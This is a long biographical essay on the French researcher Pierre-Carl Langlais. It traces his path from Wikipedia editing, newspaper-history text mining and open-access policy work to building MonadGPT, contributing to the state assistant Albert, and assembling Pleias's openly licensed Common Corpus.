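# Pierre-Carl Langlais: from Wikipedia and newspaper research to open training data for AI

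## Wikipedia editor and open-access adviser, 2006 to 2018

Pierre-Carl Langlais, known online as Alexander Doria, is a French researcher in communication studies. In 2024 he co-founded Pleias, a Paris company that builds language models. The largest AI companies train their models on text gathered from across the web, much of it under copyright, and mostly without asking permission. Langlais has tried to train models on text that anyone may lawfully copy, and for this purpose Pleias assembled Common Corpus, a collection of about two trillion tokens. He came to this work as a Wikipedia volunteer, a historian of newspapers with a doctorate on financial journalism, and an adviser on copyright and scientific publishing. He had dealt with the questions of who may copy a text and who controls where people find it in encyclopaedias and journals years before he worked on AI.

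Several terms recur in his work. An open licence, such as Creative Commons Attribution, lets anyone reuse a work on stated conditions. Works in the public domain have no copyright protection, usually because it has expired. Wikipedia is the standard example of a knowledge commons, a shared resource that a community maintains and anyone may use. A corpus is a collection of texts assembled for study or for training a model. Text and data mining is the automated analysis of large document collections, which may require copying them. A language model is a program trained on a corpus to predict text in units called tokens, which are words or parts of words.

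### Alexander Doria on Wikipedia

Langlais began contributing to the French-language Wikipedia in December 2006, according to his 2014 curriculum vitae. By 2014 he had written four of its roughly 1,500 "good articles", a quality grade that editors award. The first, in 2007, was on the composer Franz Liszt. The other three, finished between 2009 and 2011, were on the obscure Greek philosophers Herillus of Carthage, Aristocreon and Euphantus. In October 2012 fellow editors elected him administrator, a volunteer role with the power to delete pages.

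From 2011 he also wrote about Wikipedia for the French news site Rue89. His blog there, *Hôtel Wikipédia*, averaged 10,000 to 30,000 readers by his own count, and its biggest story came in April 2013.

That month France's domestic intelligence agency, the DCRI, had a Wikipedia article deleted that had been online for almost four years. It described a military radio station at Pierre-sur-Haute. According to the fullest official account, the interior ministry's October 2013 reply to the deputy Marie-Anne Chapdelaine (*Question écrite n° 23895*), the defence ministry had complained as early as June 2010 that the article revealed classified details of the chain that transmits the order to fire nuclear weapons. A first inquiry failed because the Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that runs the site, was out of reach, and the American authorities refused legal help because the data retention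 period had passed. Prosecutors opened a second inquiry after new material appeared in January 2013. The DCRI asked the Foundation to take the page down, and it refused. The DCRI then summoned the president of Wikimédia France, the French supporters' association, who had administrator's rights on the site. He risked police custody for complicity, and he deleted the article.

Early reports differ on who he was and when this happened. *French intelligence wants Wikipedia to delete online content* (2013), by the digital-rights network EDRi, dates the threat to 30 March and calls him a random volunteer. The ministry places the decisive summons in April and says that the DCRI had already interviewed him in February. The ministry is surely right about his position, since Wikimédia France itself complained on 6 April of pressure on its president, as another deputy, Christian Paul, recalled in *Question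 écrite n° 23896*. The administrator's notice to his colleagues is dated 4 April, and moules (2013) copied it out two days later in *Administrateur Wikipédia sous pression de la DCRI*.

Langlais, who was not the administrator in question, reported on the affair in a Rue89 post whose title translates as "The DCRI censors a Wikipedia page: success guaranteed". French and foreign newspapers picked it up, and *Le Monde* quoted him. The title proved accurate. Other volunteers restored the article, an English version appeared, and EDRi reported a dramatic rise in readers. Much of the supposedly secret information seems to have come from a publicly available video in which the station's commander gave a reporter a tour. The ministry maintained that the authorities had simply applied the penal code and that the case had nothing to do with freedom of expression. The case showed that, although the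 organisation that could refuse to delete an article was in the United States, French police could call in individual volunteers who also had the power to delete it.

### Voting in an encyclopaedia that rejects voting

Langlais helped to run Wikipedia and also studied it. In June 2013, at a conference on Wikipedia and science, he gave a talk on how the site's citation norm emerged between 2003 and 2009. The talk's title uses "référence nécessaire" ("citation needed"), the tag that French-speaking editors attach to unsourced statements. He also published a journal article on how editors negotiate.

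Wikipedia's founding principles state that it is not a democracy. Editors are supposed to settle matters by editing and discussing until they agree. In *La négociation contre la démocratie*, Langlais (2014) asked whether this is true. He used the political scientist Arend Lijphart's distinction between majoritarian democracies, where the larger side wins, and consensus democracies, where the main groups share power and bargain constantly. He then went through the archives of the English, French, German and Italian editions, reading the early mailing list up to 2003 and after that the pages where editors make their rules.

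He begins his account in June 2001, when the co-founder Jimmy Wales described a community that would run on informal agreement, with himself as a benevolent monarch who would use his powers sparingly. This suited a project that had only 145 active contributors in October 2001, 115 of them on the English edition. But Wales could hardly act as monarch in languages he did not edit in, so the other editions had to improvise. On 7 October 2002, Florence Devouard created a page on the French edition for collective decisions. One of the first was the choice of a logo. People voted, but the page also invited them to propose alternatives and to change their votes if a new proposal suited them.

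Later French votes were more formal. Most required a qualified majority, commonly 55, 60 or 75 per cent. When there were several options, editors often used the Condorcet method, in which the winner is the option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head count. Editors could spend up to nine months arguing over the terms of a vote before it was held. Perhaps for that reason, they gradually turned to a less formal method, the *sondage* or opinion poll. In 2012 they held 32 polls and adopted only two formal decisions. German and Italian editors also held polls. Even on the English edition, where decisions were officially made by pure consensus, editors had begun to start their comments in discussions with "Keep" or "Oppose" in bold.

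Wikipedia does vote, and often. Langlais concludes that its communities chose to stay vague about what kind of system they have, and that this is useful because editors who deny that a vote has any political meaning can treat it as a tool and change it whenever it works badly. His argument about procedure is persuasive, but his claim that no small specialised minority ever captures the debate has weaker support, because he counts polls and decisions but not the people who took part in them.

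### SavoirsCom1 and public data

In 2012 Langlais joined SavoirsCom1, a French collective that campaigns for the knowledge commons, and through it he began to testify regularly on information policy. In October 2013 he chaired a study day on the public domain at the National Assembly. On 6 February 2014 he appeared before a Senate inquiry into access to administrative documents and public data. *Rapport d'information* (Bouchoux, 2014) lists him as an administrator of the French-language Wikipedia, alongside two colleagues from public libraries, Silvère Mercier and Thomas Fourmeux. His curriculum vitae gives the subject of his testimony as access to cultural data. French citizens had had the right to obtain administrative documents since 1978, and campaigners now also wanted the right to reuse them in bulk.

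He wrote two reports that winter with Lionel Maurel, a jurist and librarian. The first, from January 2014, was on the legal status of "content mining" and went to the Conseil supérieur de la propriété littéraire et artistique (CSPLA), which advises the culture ministry on copyright. The second, dated February, was on the reuse of public-sector information and was for Étalab, the government's open-data office. Mining remained one of his subjects for years, and was among the topics of a much larger commission on scientific journals.

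### The 2016 report on open-access journals

By 2016, open access, the free online availability of scientific publications, was close to official policy. The Digital Republic law, which the French parliament passed that autumn, allows researchers to post their articles online even when a publisher's contract forbids it, provided that public money paid for at least half of the work. They may have to wait up to six months in science and medicine and up to twelve in the humanities and social sciences. In May 2016, the EU's member states had called for open access to be the default by 2020. The form it would take was still undecided. At a conference in Berlin in December 2015, the Max Planck Society had proposed to "flip" the journals. Libraries would stop paying for subscriptions and spend the same money on article processing charges (APCs), the fees that journals collect for publishing papers.

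Two working groups of the Bibliothèque scientifique numérique, a programme of the French research ministry, asked which forms of publishing the state could encourage at a time when, in the wording of the commission, scientific evaluation had failed. Langlais (2016) responded with *Etude critique des nouveaux modes « d'éditorialisation » de revues scientifiques en accès-ouvert*. He built a database of publishers, learned societies, experimental journals and software suppliers, interviewed people who worked for them, and reanalysed existing data, including a survey of 20,000 researchers. The sample ranged from Elsevier and Nature's publisher to ReScience, a journal of replications hosted on the code-hosting site GitHub.

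He began with journals' editorial software. Editorial Manager, a commercial system, handled nearly 7,000 journals and ScholarOne more than 3,000. Open Journal Systems, which is free, served between 9,000 and 24,000; its makers did not know the exact number because journals install it on their own machines. The commercial systems had become platforms in the same sense as Facebook. They hosted manuscripts, connected them to outside databases and suggested referees by comparing a submission's vocabulary with that of a large corpus of articles. PLOS, a non-profit publisher, reportedly paid about €7 million a year for Editorial Manager, some 15 per cent of PLOS's revenue, and was building a replacement.

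Langlais found that "open" peer review, the checking of papers by other researchers before publication, covered a range of experiments. They differed in whether reviewers gave their names, what form their comments took, and where those comments could be shared afterwards. The *British Medical Journal* merely published the correspondence. The *Self-Journal of Science* put papers online at once and counted them as accepted when five members had approved them, without an editor's involvement. Commenters on PubPeer, a forum for anonymous comments on published work, had caught frauds that journals had missed, though Langlais doubted that the forum could judge whether a study mattered to its field. The journal *VertigO* invited all its readers to comment on manuscripts and received none, while letters to chosen reviewers worked far better. He proposed running several systems side by side and displaying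 their verdicts together in open archives, the repositories where researchers deposit their papers.

The comparison of funding models is the part with the most direct bearing on budgets.

| Model | Who pays | What Langlais found | His judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article processing charges | Authors or their institutions | $1,495 at *PLOS ONE*, about $5,000 at *Nature Communications* | Prices may keep rising, since authors are buying reputation |
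| Sale of data about users | Institutions that buy research metrics | Elsevier had bought the reference manager Mendeley and the archive SSRN | Possibly more profitable for Elsevier than the charges |
| Additional services | Libraries and readers | OpenEdition keeps web pages free and sells PDF and EPUB versions | Spending stays under control because it pays for measurable work |
| Non-commercial publishing | Universities, library consortia, volunteers | About two thirds of the journals in the main open-access directory charge neither author nor reader | Workable, but such journals stay small and win few subsidies |

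Langlais based his case for the last row on a hidden subsidy. Odile Contat and Anne-Solweig Gremillet had calculated that French journals in the humanities and social sciences already used a median of €1,600 of university staff time per article to manage peer review and correct texts. *PLOS ONE* charged authors about the same. At Episciences, which builds journals on top of open archives, the unavoidable secretarial work cost about €200. Langlais reasoned that redirecting the existing subsidy would fund open access without new money. His calculation is appealing but weakly supported. The €200 figure comes from an interview with Laurent Romary, who was speaking for the project, and a median for French humanities journals is a poor guide to what a selective physics journal spends. An editor at the American Physical Society told Langlais that such journals lose money on every paper they reject.

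Elsevier bought SSRN as he was finishing, which sharpened his conclusion that control of the infrastructure mattered as much as access. Open licences prevent anyone from appropriating the texts, but they don't stop a company from buying the site where everybody reads them. Many of SSRN's contributors had apparently believed that it was a non-profit organisation and could not be sold. He pointed out that Wikipedia was comparable in scale to Elsevier, with close to 100,000 regular contributors and tens of millions of articles, and that it governed itself. He argued that researchers, librarians and toolmakers could run publishing platforms in the same way, but admitted that the collective effort across borders to build them was missing.

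Langlais therefore recommended that the state help pay for free publishing software or lend developers to it, and that it count datasets and code as research output alongside articles. He proposed a small levy on every subscription renewal and APC, a "1% for innovation", to fund new models, and grants with minimal paperwork for very small journals. Researchers would have the right to use a little of their working time for non-commercial projects. *Critical study of the new ways of "editorialising" open access scientific journals* (2016), the summary published on the ministry's open-science site, Ouvrir la science, adds bonuses for those who contribute and an end to judging careers by crude citation scores. He objected to the Max Planck plan because a flip would at best preserve present spending, while new models might cut it.

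### The text-mining exception

Another recommendation was a copyright exception for text and data mining in research. Part of the case for it was that mining is fast. A project called Text2Genome had extracted genomic data from several million articles in a few months. Langlais was also interested in how mined facts could become encyclopaedia articles. A program called StrepHit was going to extract facts from scientific publications into Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, and software could then turn Wikidata entries into articles for languages that had few of them. He saw a danger that facts would lose their sources in the process. Only about a fifth of the statements in Wikidata had an external reference.

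Text mining raised a legal problem because it requires copying. Copyright does not protect the facts that miners look for, but a computer must copy whole texts to find them, and a research team must share those copies among its members, which goes beyond the private copying that French law tolerates. A library's subscription did not solve the problem, because the large publishers could forbid mining by contract even to subscribers with lawful access to every article. *Fouille de textes et de données dans le contexte de la loi* explains that they relied on a separate European right that protects databases. The CSPLA ran its own inquiry after receiving the report by Langlais and Maurel. The lawyers who led it, Martin and de Carvalho (2014), wrote in *Mission sur l’exploration de données* that mining is new in that it exploits a work without aiming to reproduce it.

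Langlais returned to the subject in a 2018 chapter for a guide to handling data in the humanities and social sciences, *Les robots sont-ils des lecteurs comme les autres ?* ("Are robots readers like any others?"). In the United States, Japan and Canada, he writes, existing exceptions had made the right to mine a practical extension of the right to read. The EU's 2001 copyright directive was too restrictive for European countries to do the same, so they had to legislate. Britain did so in 2014, and France and Germany followed. He calls the French version a partly failed attempt. It covered only texts in or attached to scientific writings, which left out the web and social media, and it allowed only designated bodies to keep the copies. He also argues that the exceptions helped to organise mining as a scientific practice, because applying them obliged researchers to agree on common norms and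 infrastructure. In the 2016 report he had cited the launch of ContentMine, a project to collect hundreds of millions of facts from the literature, straight after the British reform. This gives his argument some support, but one project is not enough to establish it.

The EU settled most of the research question in 2019. Its new copyright directive, as the CSPLA summarises it, contains two exceptions for mining. Article 3 covers scientific research, and rightholders cannot object. The other lets anyone, including companies, mine for any purpose unless rightholders opt out. France finished transposing the directive with an ordinance of 24 November 2021. Maurel (2025) told an audience of researchers that under these rules a team may keep its copies if it stores them securely, and may let other researchers reuse them as long as nobody exposes the source files.

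Legislators drafted the exceptions with document analysis in mind, and in October 2025 Maurel described a continuing dispute over whether they apply to artificial intelligence. A Hungarian court had referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice that year. A company that trains its models on copyrighted text in Europe depends on the answer, and on rightholders not having opted out. The answer matters much less to a company that uses only public-domain and openly licensed works and respects the licences.

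## Doctorate, newspaper archives and first language models, 2011 to 2023

While he was campaigning for the right to mine texts, Langlais was writing a doctorate that depended on mining. He used the nineteenth-century French press, which he could copy without permission because it is in the public domain. He worked at CELSA, the Sorbonne's school of journalism and communication, in information and communication sciences, a French discipline that covers the media and the documents and techniques behind them. In a note to *Entre connaissance et intérêt*, Langlais (2016) names Adeline Wrona as his supervisor and describes his subject as the stock-exchange column in daily newspapers, from its emergence in the eighteenth century to its recent disappearance.

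### The stock-exchange column

His thesis, *The formation of the stock exchange section in the french daily press*, stops at 1870. He studied how a kind of text with no fixed form became a standard newspaper section. He dated the start of the French version to 29 January 1838, when the *Journal des débats* published the first "Revue de la Bourse de Paris", written by Isaac Pereire, a businessman and follower of the social theorist Saint-Simon. By the late 1850s every large general daily employed a *bulletinier*, a columnist who went to the exchange each day.

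Financial coverage developed earlier in London. In a companion article on *The Times*, Langlais found that the paper's coverage was little more than a raw list of prices until the early 1810s. The 1815 debate over the corn laws led it to pay more attention to economics, and in the following decade Thomas Alsager, an entrepreneur and music critic, set up a daily digest of trade news. In Langlais's view, *The Times* became a regulator of the City alongside the courts and Parliament after a forgery scandal in 1840 and the resulting court case. He thought the section's looseness had helped because it left room for subjective statements. He had valued the vagueness of Wikipedia's voting rules for a similar reason.

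Stock-exchange columns were hard to find in newspaper archives. Langlais pointed out in *Poésie et vérité d’un journalisme de données* (2015) that an index to the newspaper *Le Temps*, begun in the early 1960s, left out the daily stock tables and the weekly financial bulletin because such regular items did not suit a systematic inventory. Searching for "bourse" in Gallica, the French National Library's online collection, was too broad because it covered the entire newspaper. So he wrote a program, Pyllica, to collect the library's digitised pages. He extracted all the weekly stock-exchange columns that the *Journal des débats* published between 1838 and 1870 and stored the text in a database. He could then use text mining to count words and set phrases by year and to guess who wrote the columns.

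The text came from OCR (optical character recognition), software that turns a scanned page into text by matching each printed shape to an ideal letter. The same shape tends to produce the same mistake, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. In the 1852 columns, one of the most frequent words is "celte", French for "Celtic", presumably because the software misread "cette" ("this"). Counts of "cette" are therefore too low. In older books, the software reads the long s as an f. If print quality changes from one decade to the next, a graph may show a change in journalists' style that didn't happen. Langlais argued that researchers must act as editors and correct their texts.

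A bigger collection does not remove the problem, because libraries digitise unevenly. To measure the distortion, Langlais compared the economics books on Gallica for 1815 to 1830 with those in the *Bibliographie de France*, a printed list from the time. Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts word frequencies in about a tenth of all published books, was no help with newspapers. Its makers had filtered out serials as far as they could, partly because many were dated by their first issue.

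Automated attribution suggested that many unknown authors had written the column in its first decade. He used the rate of recurring formulas to trace how the writing became more individual between 1852 and 1870, at a time when a law on signatures had brought columnists out of anonymity. Columnists also began to use figures to persuade, as in a table in *Le Siècle* on 22 March 1852. They came to think in cycles as well as in regular periods. Mortimer d'Ocagne wrote in *La Presse* in 1862 that the exchange was hard to foresee day by day, but that a study of long periods could connect causes with effects. The finding about unknown authors is the least certain of these because attribution relies on word patterns that OCR damages, while the reading of the table does not depend on statistics.

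The French Society of Information and Communication Science gave the thesis its 2016 prize, according to Langlais's profile at SCAI, the Sorbonne's artificial intelligence centre.

### Numapresse

After a thesis that mined one column in one newspaper, Langlais worked as a postdoctoral researcher on Numapresse, a project on the French press from the nineteenth century to the present. The team wanted to trace how genres emerged and became established, how journalists copied one another, and which turns of rhetoric recurred. The French national research agency (ANR) funded the project with €416,362 for 48 months from September 2017. SCAI lists Langlais as coordinator, but the ANR's project record, *From Paper to Screen* (2017), names Marie-Ève Thérenty, and the ANR is the better authority on who led the project. Langlais presented the project's tools to other researchers, so he may have coordinated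 the computing.

They started with about 1.5 terabytes of files from leading dailies and weeklies published between 1814 and 1945, as Langlais explained in *The Numapresse project* (2018). Besides the text, the library's files recorded each word's position on the page, the size of the type and the OCR software's confidence in its reading. From September 2019 the project had the detailed files of all the national dailies on Gallica, though Langlais warned in *Les optiques de la lecture distante* (2021) that the digitised collections were still incomplete.

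To classify articles by genre, he drew up a list of genres, chose sample issues, labelled their texts by hand, and then tested and adjusted the model, often going back a step. The model was a support vector machine, an algorithm that learns from labelled examples where to draw the boundary between classes. It identified each genre by its typical words. He trained one model to recognise ten genres in newspapers from 1835 to 1855, using ten issues of the *Journal des débats*, and another to recognise twenty genres in newspapers from 1920 to 1940, using twenty issues of four dailies. He planned a separate model for each period of twenty or thirty years because vocabulary changes.

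The models gave each block of text a probability for several genres, which let Langlais find texts that mixed genres. A fencing report of 31 January 1922, written in the manner of Alexandre Dumas, scored 35 per cent for sport and 30 per cent for serial novel. *Le Figaro* once ran a stock-exchange section partly in verse. The training sample was very small, at ten issues, and Langlais admitted he sometimes could not classify a text himself. The results are therefore more reliable for long trends than for single articles.

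Some trends are clear. Film coverage grew through the first half of the twentieth century, with a gap during the First World War, and in 1928 it peaked every Friday because of a weekly supplement. Stock exchange coverage between 1820 and 1870 followed booms and crises. Langlais also deliberately applied models to periods they were not designed for, to look for early examples of later genres. The *Journal des débats* had no sports section in 1836, but this method found a long article from that September on horse races at the Champ de Mars.

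Langlais used signatures to study the people who wrote for the newspapers. The most prolific signed contributor to *Le Matin* in 1935 was its weatherman, Gabriel Guilbert, whom Langlais could not find in any bibliographic database. At *La Liberté* between 1865 and 1870, women held much more precarious positions than men.

He traced reprints with a method from Viral Texts, a project led by Ryan Cordell. Checking every pair among 100,000 paragraphs would take five billion comparisons, and OCR errors mean that two copies rarely match exactly. The program therefore looks first for short runs of words that two paragraphs share, and treats those pairs as probable reprints. For 1866 it found 108 articles that appeared in at least one French and one Canadian newspaper. One report on the conflict between Austria and Prussia came out in Vienna on 17 March, in translation in the *Journal des débats*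 on 21 March, and in the *Courrier du Canada* on 11 April. Most reprints took 12 to 20 days, the usual time for a steamer to cross the Atlantic, and they tended to arrive in clusters, which is consistent with delivery by mail ship.

By 2021 the team had gathered 4,000 weekly film supplements from ten dailies. It had also built a digital reader that extracts serial novels such as *The Count of Monte Cristo* from the newspaper and shows the instalments in sequence. In 2018 Langlais still considered automatic recognition of whole articles an unsolved problem, and said that digital libraries' contractors mostly used workers in developing countries to do it. He mentioned in *Redefining the cultural history of newspapers with artificial intelligence* that Numapresse had become a pilot project for the National Library's future data lab.

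Most readers of old newspapers will never train a classifier and depend on their library's search page. In *Digital interfaces of historical newspapers* (2021), Pfanzelter, Oberbichler, Langlais and two colleagues asked how libraries could add better tools without making their sites too complicated, and how one site could serve different groups of users. They made recommendations but said they had no definite answers.

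He later took part in a study of much older texts. The historian Charles Seignobos and the essayist Denis de Rougemont had argued that love became far more important in French culture in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Camps, Baumard and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Make Love or War?* on a new corpus of medieval epics and romances, the largest available. They found that love expanded as a theme in the thirteenth and early fourteenth centuries, then contracted at about the time of the late medieval crisis, though the link with the crisis is only a correlation. The findings partly support the conjecture, but the growth came later than the two writers had proposed.

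### Opsci and the move to language models

Camps and colleagues list Langlais's affiliation as OpSci, a Paris company where he had become head of research. OpSci says it uses AI to analyse public opinion and the risks of manipulated information (*OPSCI.AI*, disinfocode.eu).

Langlais's work on social media was related to his earlier research. He had written a book on the history of fake news before the internet, and in The SI Lab's interview *Pierre-Carl Langlais* (2023), he called his speciality "panoramic reading", meaning building automatic categories that let someone survey a huge collection and then zoom in on a new idea or a suspicious anomaly. But social media were a less stable archive. When opsci studied ten years of discussion about nuclear energy on Twitter and Facebook, he found that the platforms had changed so much that most of their metrics were unusable over that span. The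 firm began to build its own collections in case the networks failed.

In the same interview, he said he had started with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers derived from the words around it, and had moved on to BERT and GPT, larger neural networks that handle words in context. He now trained models himself, which he said was no longer especially hard thanks to open-source software. Most of the work was in the training and in documenting what went into a model and what came out. He also thought that knowledge of the material mattered more as the techniques grew more sophisticated, and his next model gave that view some support.

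### MonadGPT

In November 2023 Langlais released MonadGPT, a chatbot meant to show what ChatGPT might have been like in the seventeenth century. He made it by fine-tuning Mistral-Hermes 2, which means training that existing model further on a smaller set of texts. Mistral-Hermes 2 has about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. According to the model's page, *MonadGPT*, the texts were 11,000 early modern works in English, French and Latin, mostly from Gallica and Early English Books Online.

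The model reproduces old beliefs as well as old spelling. In Langlais's sample conversations, its answers include the Sun among the planets and attribute a user's poor health to melancholy or a cold liver. Its reply about travel to the Moon is that "we are like those that would go to Heaven in a Basket". Langlais advises against following its medical advice. He also notes that it sometimes starts in the middle of an argument, ignores an instruction or slips into nearly modern English, and that its Latin is poor.

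When a user asked for the training data, he held it back until he could attribute each excerpt. Copyright did not require attribution because the texts were in the public domain, as he confirmed in the discussion that mrfakename opened in *Dataset*, but he wanted people who built on the data to be able to trace it. He had worried about the same problem in 2016, with facts that lose their sources when they are added to Wikidata.

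In its *Call for PhD*, the French AI institute PRAIRIE later proposed using such models to simulate people of the past and give them psychological questionnaires, to estimate, for example, how authoritarian a period was. It cited MonadGPT as an example. MonadGPT is poorly suited to this because its base model had already learned from modern text, and fine-tuning on 11,000 old works masks the modern influence without removing it. Willison, a software developer, has described a 2026 chatbot that avoids this problem, Mr. Chatterbox, which was trained only on 28,035 historical books. It has roughly 340 million parameters, making it about twenty times smaller than MonadGPT.

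### Who built Albert

Albert is the French state's AI assistant for civil servants. On 12 December 2023 the government announced in DINUM's press release *Intelligence artificielle* (2023) that DINUM, its central digital department, was developing a "sovereign, free and open" tool created by and for public servants. It planned to try the tool first with volunteer advisers at France services, the network of local offices that help people with paperwork. According to the same press release, a trial separate from Albert, which began in October with about 1,000 civil servants, had used AI to cut the average time for answering users' online comments from seven days to three.

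Albert is a family of models. AgentPublic, the French administration's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists two of them under DINUM: Guillaume Tell, fine-tuned from a model by the French company Mistral, and Albert Light, fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 2. The state controlled the finished assistant, but neither Mistral nor Meta had published the texts they had trained the underlying models on.

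The page lists Langlais and Pierre-Etienne Devineau as the contacts for technical questions. Langlais's own Hugging Face account also has code that runs a demonstration of Albert for Tchap, the state's messaging service, which also suggests he did hands-on work. In the demonstration, a small model classifies whether a question requires a search of reference documents, a larger one generates the answer, and the user sees the sources.

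Company biographies give different accounts of who built Albert. LIX's *Anastasia Stasenko*, a profile of the opsci colleague who later founded Pleias with Langlais, lists Albert as one of her recent projects, developed in collaboration with Étalab. By 2026, her speaker's biography for State of Open Con credited Pleias with building it under her leadership. Pleias cannot have built the version announced in December 2023, because the company did not exist until 2024. Government sources indicate that DINUM built Albert and that Langlais was one of the main technical people working on its models. Opsci was probably a partner, though the only source for this is Stasenko's earlier biography. In a December 2025 entry, the OECD still described Albert as being tested in various administrations.

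## Founding Pleias and building Common Corpus, 2024 to 2025

Langlais had begun work on an open alternative to the models behind Albert before the government announced the assistant. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Rosas Hinostroza et al., 2025) dates the idea to May 2023, when Langlais and his colleagues planned a corpus of 100 to 140 billion tokens for the French public services and a small model that anyone could reproduce from it. They started with French-PD, 85 billion words of public-domain books and newspapers, largely from the Gallica collections he had mined for his doctorate.

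Langlais founded Pleias in Paris in 2024 with Anastasia Stasenko and Ivan Yamshchikov (AI World, 2025). He knew digitised archives and had trained models on them. Stasenko, his former colleague at opsci, became chief executive. She teaches data analysis and digital strategy at Sorbonne-Nouvelle University, and State of Open Con credits her with coordinating Common Corpus. Yamshchikov is an AI researcher at the technical university of Würzburg-Schweinfurt in Germany.

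Much of the support for Pleias was public. The French Ministry of Culture and DINUM backed the corpus through Langu:IA, a state start-up that helps developers find French-language training data. Pleias also had time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer, according to *Pleias 1.0* (2025) by GENCI, the French agency that allocates time on such machines. Mozilla included Pleias in its Builders programme. The Wikimedia Foundation's commercial arm and the German Wikimedia association helped with the text of Wikipedia and Wikidata.

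Pleias gives Common Corpus away, so its income must come from elsewhere. Mozilla's *Pleias* describes the business as document and data processing for regulated industries. The research firm Verdantix lists two products. Stratum processes a client's documents on the client's own machines, without outside services, and Synth generates synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. A bank or hospital that is not allowed to send its files to an American provider would be an obvious customer.

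### The case for AI as a commons

Langlais explained his reasons in an April 2024 talk to Open Future, a European think tank that works on the digital commons. He argued that AI's abilities come directly from its training corpus and that it is not an autonomous intelligence. He called large models cultural models because they now handle many languages and formats. On this view, whoever selects the training texts also decides which culture the model will reproduce. Open Future's *Common Corpus* (2024) records one of his examples, the outsourced workers in poorer countries who annotate data for AI companies. Models pick up these workers' conversational style, so cheap labour may also introduce linguistic bias.

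He also argued that language models were "a corrosive force for the Digital Commons". Volunteers and librarians had built web archives to preserve pages, and companies had used them as raw material for commercial products. In the paper a year later, he and his co-authors cited an estimate that websites' terms of service now restricted 45 per cent of C4, a widely used collection of web text. Some free-knowledge projects had put up defences against AI crawlers that also made access worse for human readers.

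His third argument was that an open corpus would lower the value of copyrighted data and so let smaller firms compete. The *New York Times* was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over its articles, and he expected such lawsuits to push AI companies into paid licences with publishers. Google had already signed one with Reddit, and OpenAI with *Le Monde*. Only the largest firms could afford many of these. He told Euronews that the *Le Monde* agreement was a big concern because one of France's most important newspapers might have to obey American companies. His argument about competition is plausible only for text that has a free substitute. A newspaper from 1880 can help teach a model French, but it can't supply current news.

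Langlais also wanted communities to fine-tune open models for their own needs. French civil servants had done this with Albert, and Pleias was working on models in Ukraine and Senegal.

### From 500 billion words to two trillion tokens

Pleias released the first Common Corpus in March 2024, with 500 billion words from libraries and other heritage collections, including 180 billion in English, 110 billion in French and 30 billion in German. According to the announcement, which Willison quoted at the time, this was only part of what they had collected, because checking copyright terms took so long. Transcripts of openly licensed YouTube videos followed in April and financial documents in July. In November Pleias merged everything into one corpus of about two trillion tokens, and in February 2025 it released the version the paper describes, in time for the Paris AI summit.

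| Collection | Contents | Words (billions) | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | Public-domain books and newspapers | 550 | 886 |
| Open Government | Laws, court cases, patents, company filings | 258 | 407 |
| Open Code | Openly licensed software from GitHub | 78 | 283 |
| Open Science | Articles and theses, mostly found through the catalogue OpenAlex | 147 | 281 |
| Open Web | Wikipedia, Wikisource, Stack Exchange, transcripts of about two million YouTube videos | 33 | 73 |
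| Open Semantic | Wikidata | 23 | 68 |

Measured in words, Common Corpus slightly more than doubled, to 1.09 trillion. The growth looks larger because the first figure is in words and the later one is in tokens. Most of the increase came from new kinds of text, since the heritage material was already nearly complete in March 2024.

Published token counts for Common Corpus differ for two reasons. First, they depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Pleias used its own, which has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, and another tokenizer would give a different total for the same text. The mix of material also matters, because Pleias's tokenizer produces 3.6 tokens per word for code and 1.6 for books and newspapers. Second, Pleias keeps changing the corpus. Langlais and his co-authors counted 1,998,647,168,282 tokens, whereas Techdirt's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global*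 gives 2.267 trillion after an update that added material from Asia, Africa and Brazil. Comparisons with other corpora can therefore be no more precise than "about two trillion" tokens.

English accounts for just under half of the tokens and French for 14 per cent. Latin comes fifth, ahead of Italian. The corpus is a little less varied than it appears in the table, because documents from the United States patent office make up almost half of Open Government.

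Wikidata needed the most conversion. Its entries are coded triples such as "Q41309 | P:27 | Q171150", which a language model can hardly use. Pleias and the German Wikimedia association replaced the codes with their labels in about 300 languages, so this triple becomes "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary".

Langlais and colleagues describe an "open data paradox", in which most freely usable text is missing from the usual training sets. Those sets start from web crawls, and less than 2 per cent of a crawl remains after filtering for open licences. Reports, theses and old newspapers are mostly in PDF files and library databases that the crawlers' tools handle badly. This explains how a small company could assemble so much text and why it needed extensive repair.

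### A newspaper report from 1793

The paper on Common Corpus uses the digitised text of a news report from Stockholm, printed in the *Mercure français* on 25 January 1793, as an example of bad OCR. According to the report, a General Toll was leaving for Warsaw as envoy, and the regent, alarmed by unrest over a man named Thorild, had ordered the garrison to load its weapons.

Pleias starts by checking a work's copyright status. For most authors, it requires that 70 years have passed since their death, and it looks up missing dates of death in Wikidata. For American authors, it requires 95 years since publication. Newspapers have too many contributors to check individually, so Pleias accepts those printed before 1884, assuming that no contributor lived beyond 1954. It also assumes that scanning a public-domain work creates no new rights, in line with the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The *Mercure*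 easily meets these criteria. The status of some other newspapers is less clear, because the corpus includes German ones up to 1957 and American ones up to 1963. Pleias seems to have relied on the judgement of the libraries that released them, which is reasonable but weaker than its own rule.

Next, a program called Segmentext divides the text into titles, dates, body text and leftovers such as page numbers. It works from the characters alone because the layout is often lost. In the *Mercure* it should label "Stockholm, 25 December 1792" as a date.

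A second program, OCRoscope, estimates how damaged the text is without having a clean copy to compare it with. It uses language-detection software, which identifies the whole report as French with more than 99 per cent confidence. OCRoscope then repeats the test on short overlapping runs of seven pieces of text. Intact runs still look French, but damaged ones such as "n k M p v riote Thorild" don't resemble any language. In this report 41 per cent of the runs fail, which gives a quality score of 59 per cent. The National Library estimated that 85 per cent of the words in the whole document were correct. The two measures are different, since one bad word can spoil several runs, but anyone who relied on the library's figure would expect a much cleaner text.

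A slower model, OCRerrcr, can mark the words that are probably wrong, and another, OCRonos, corrects the text. In the published example, OCRonos turns the lightly damaged "Theguaran tees offered cover death" into "The guarantees offered cover death". Langlais and his co-authors admit that on badly damaged text, OCRonos may rewrite rather than strictly correct. This is a risk for a report like the one from Stockholm, where the illegible words surround a proper name and a fluent guess would be hard to detect. This risk matters less for training a model than for the kind of newspaper history Langlais used to write.

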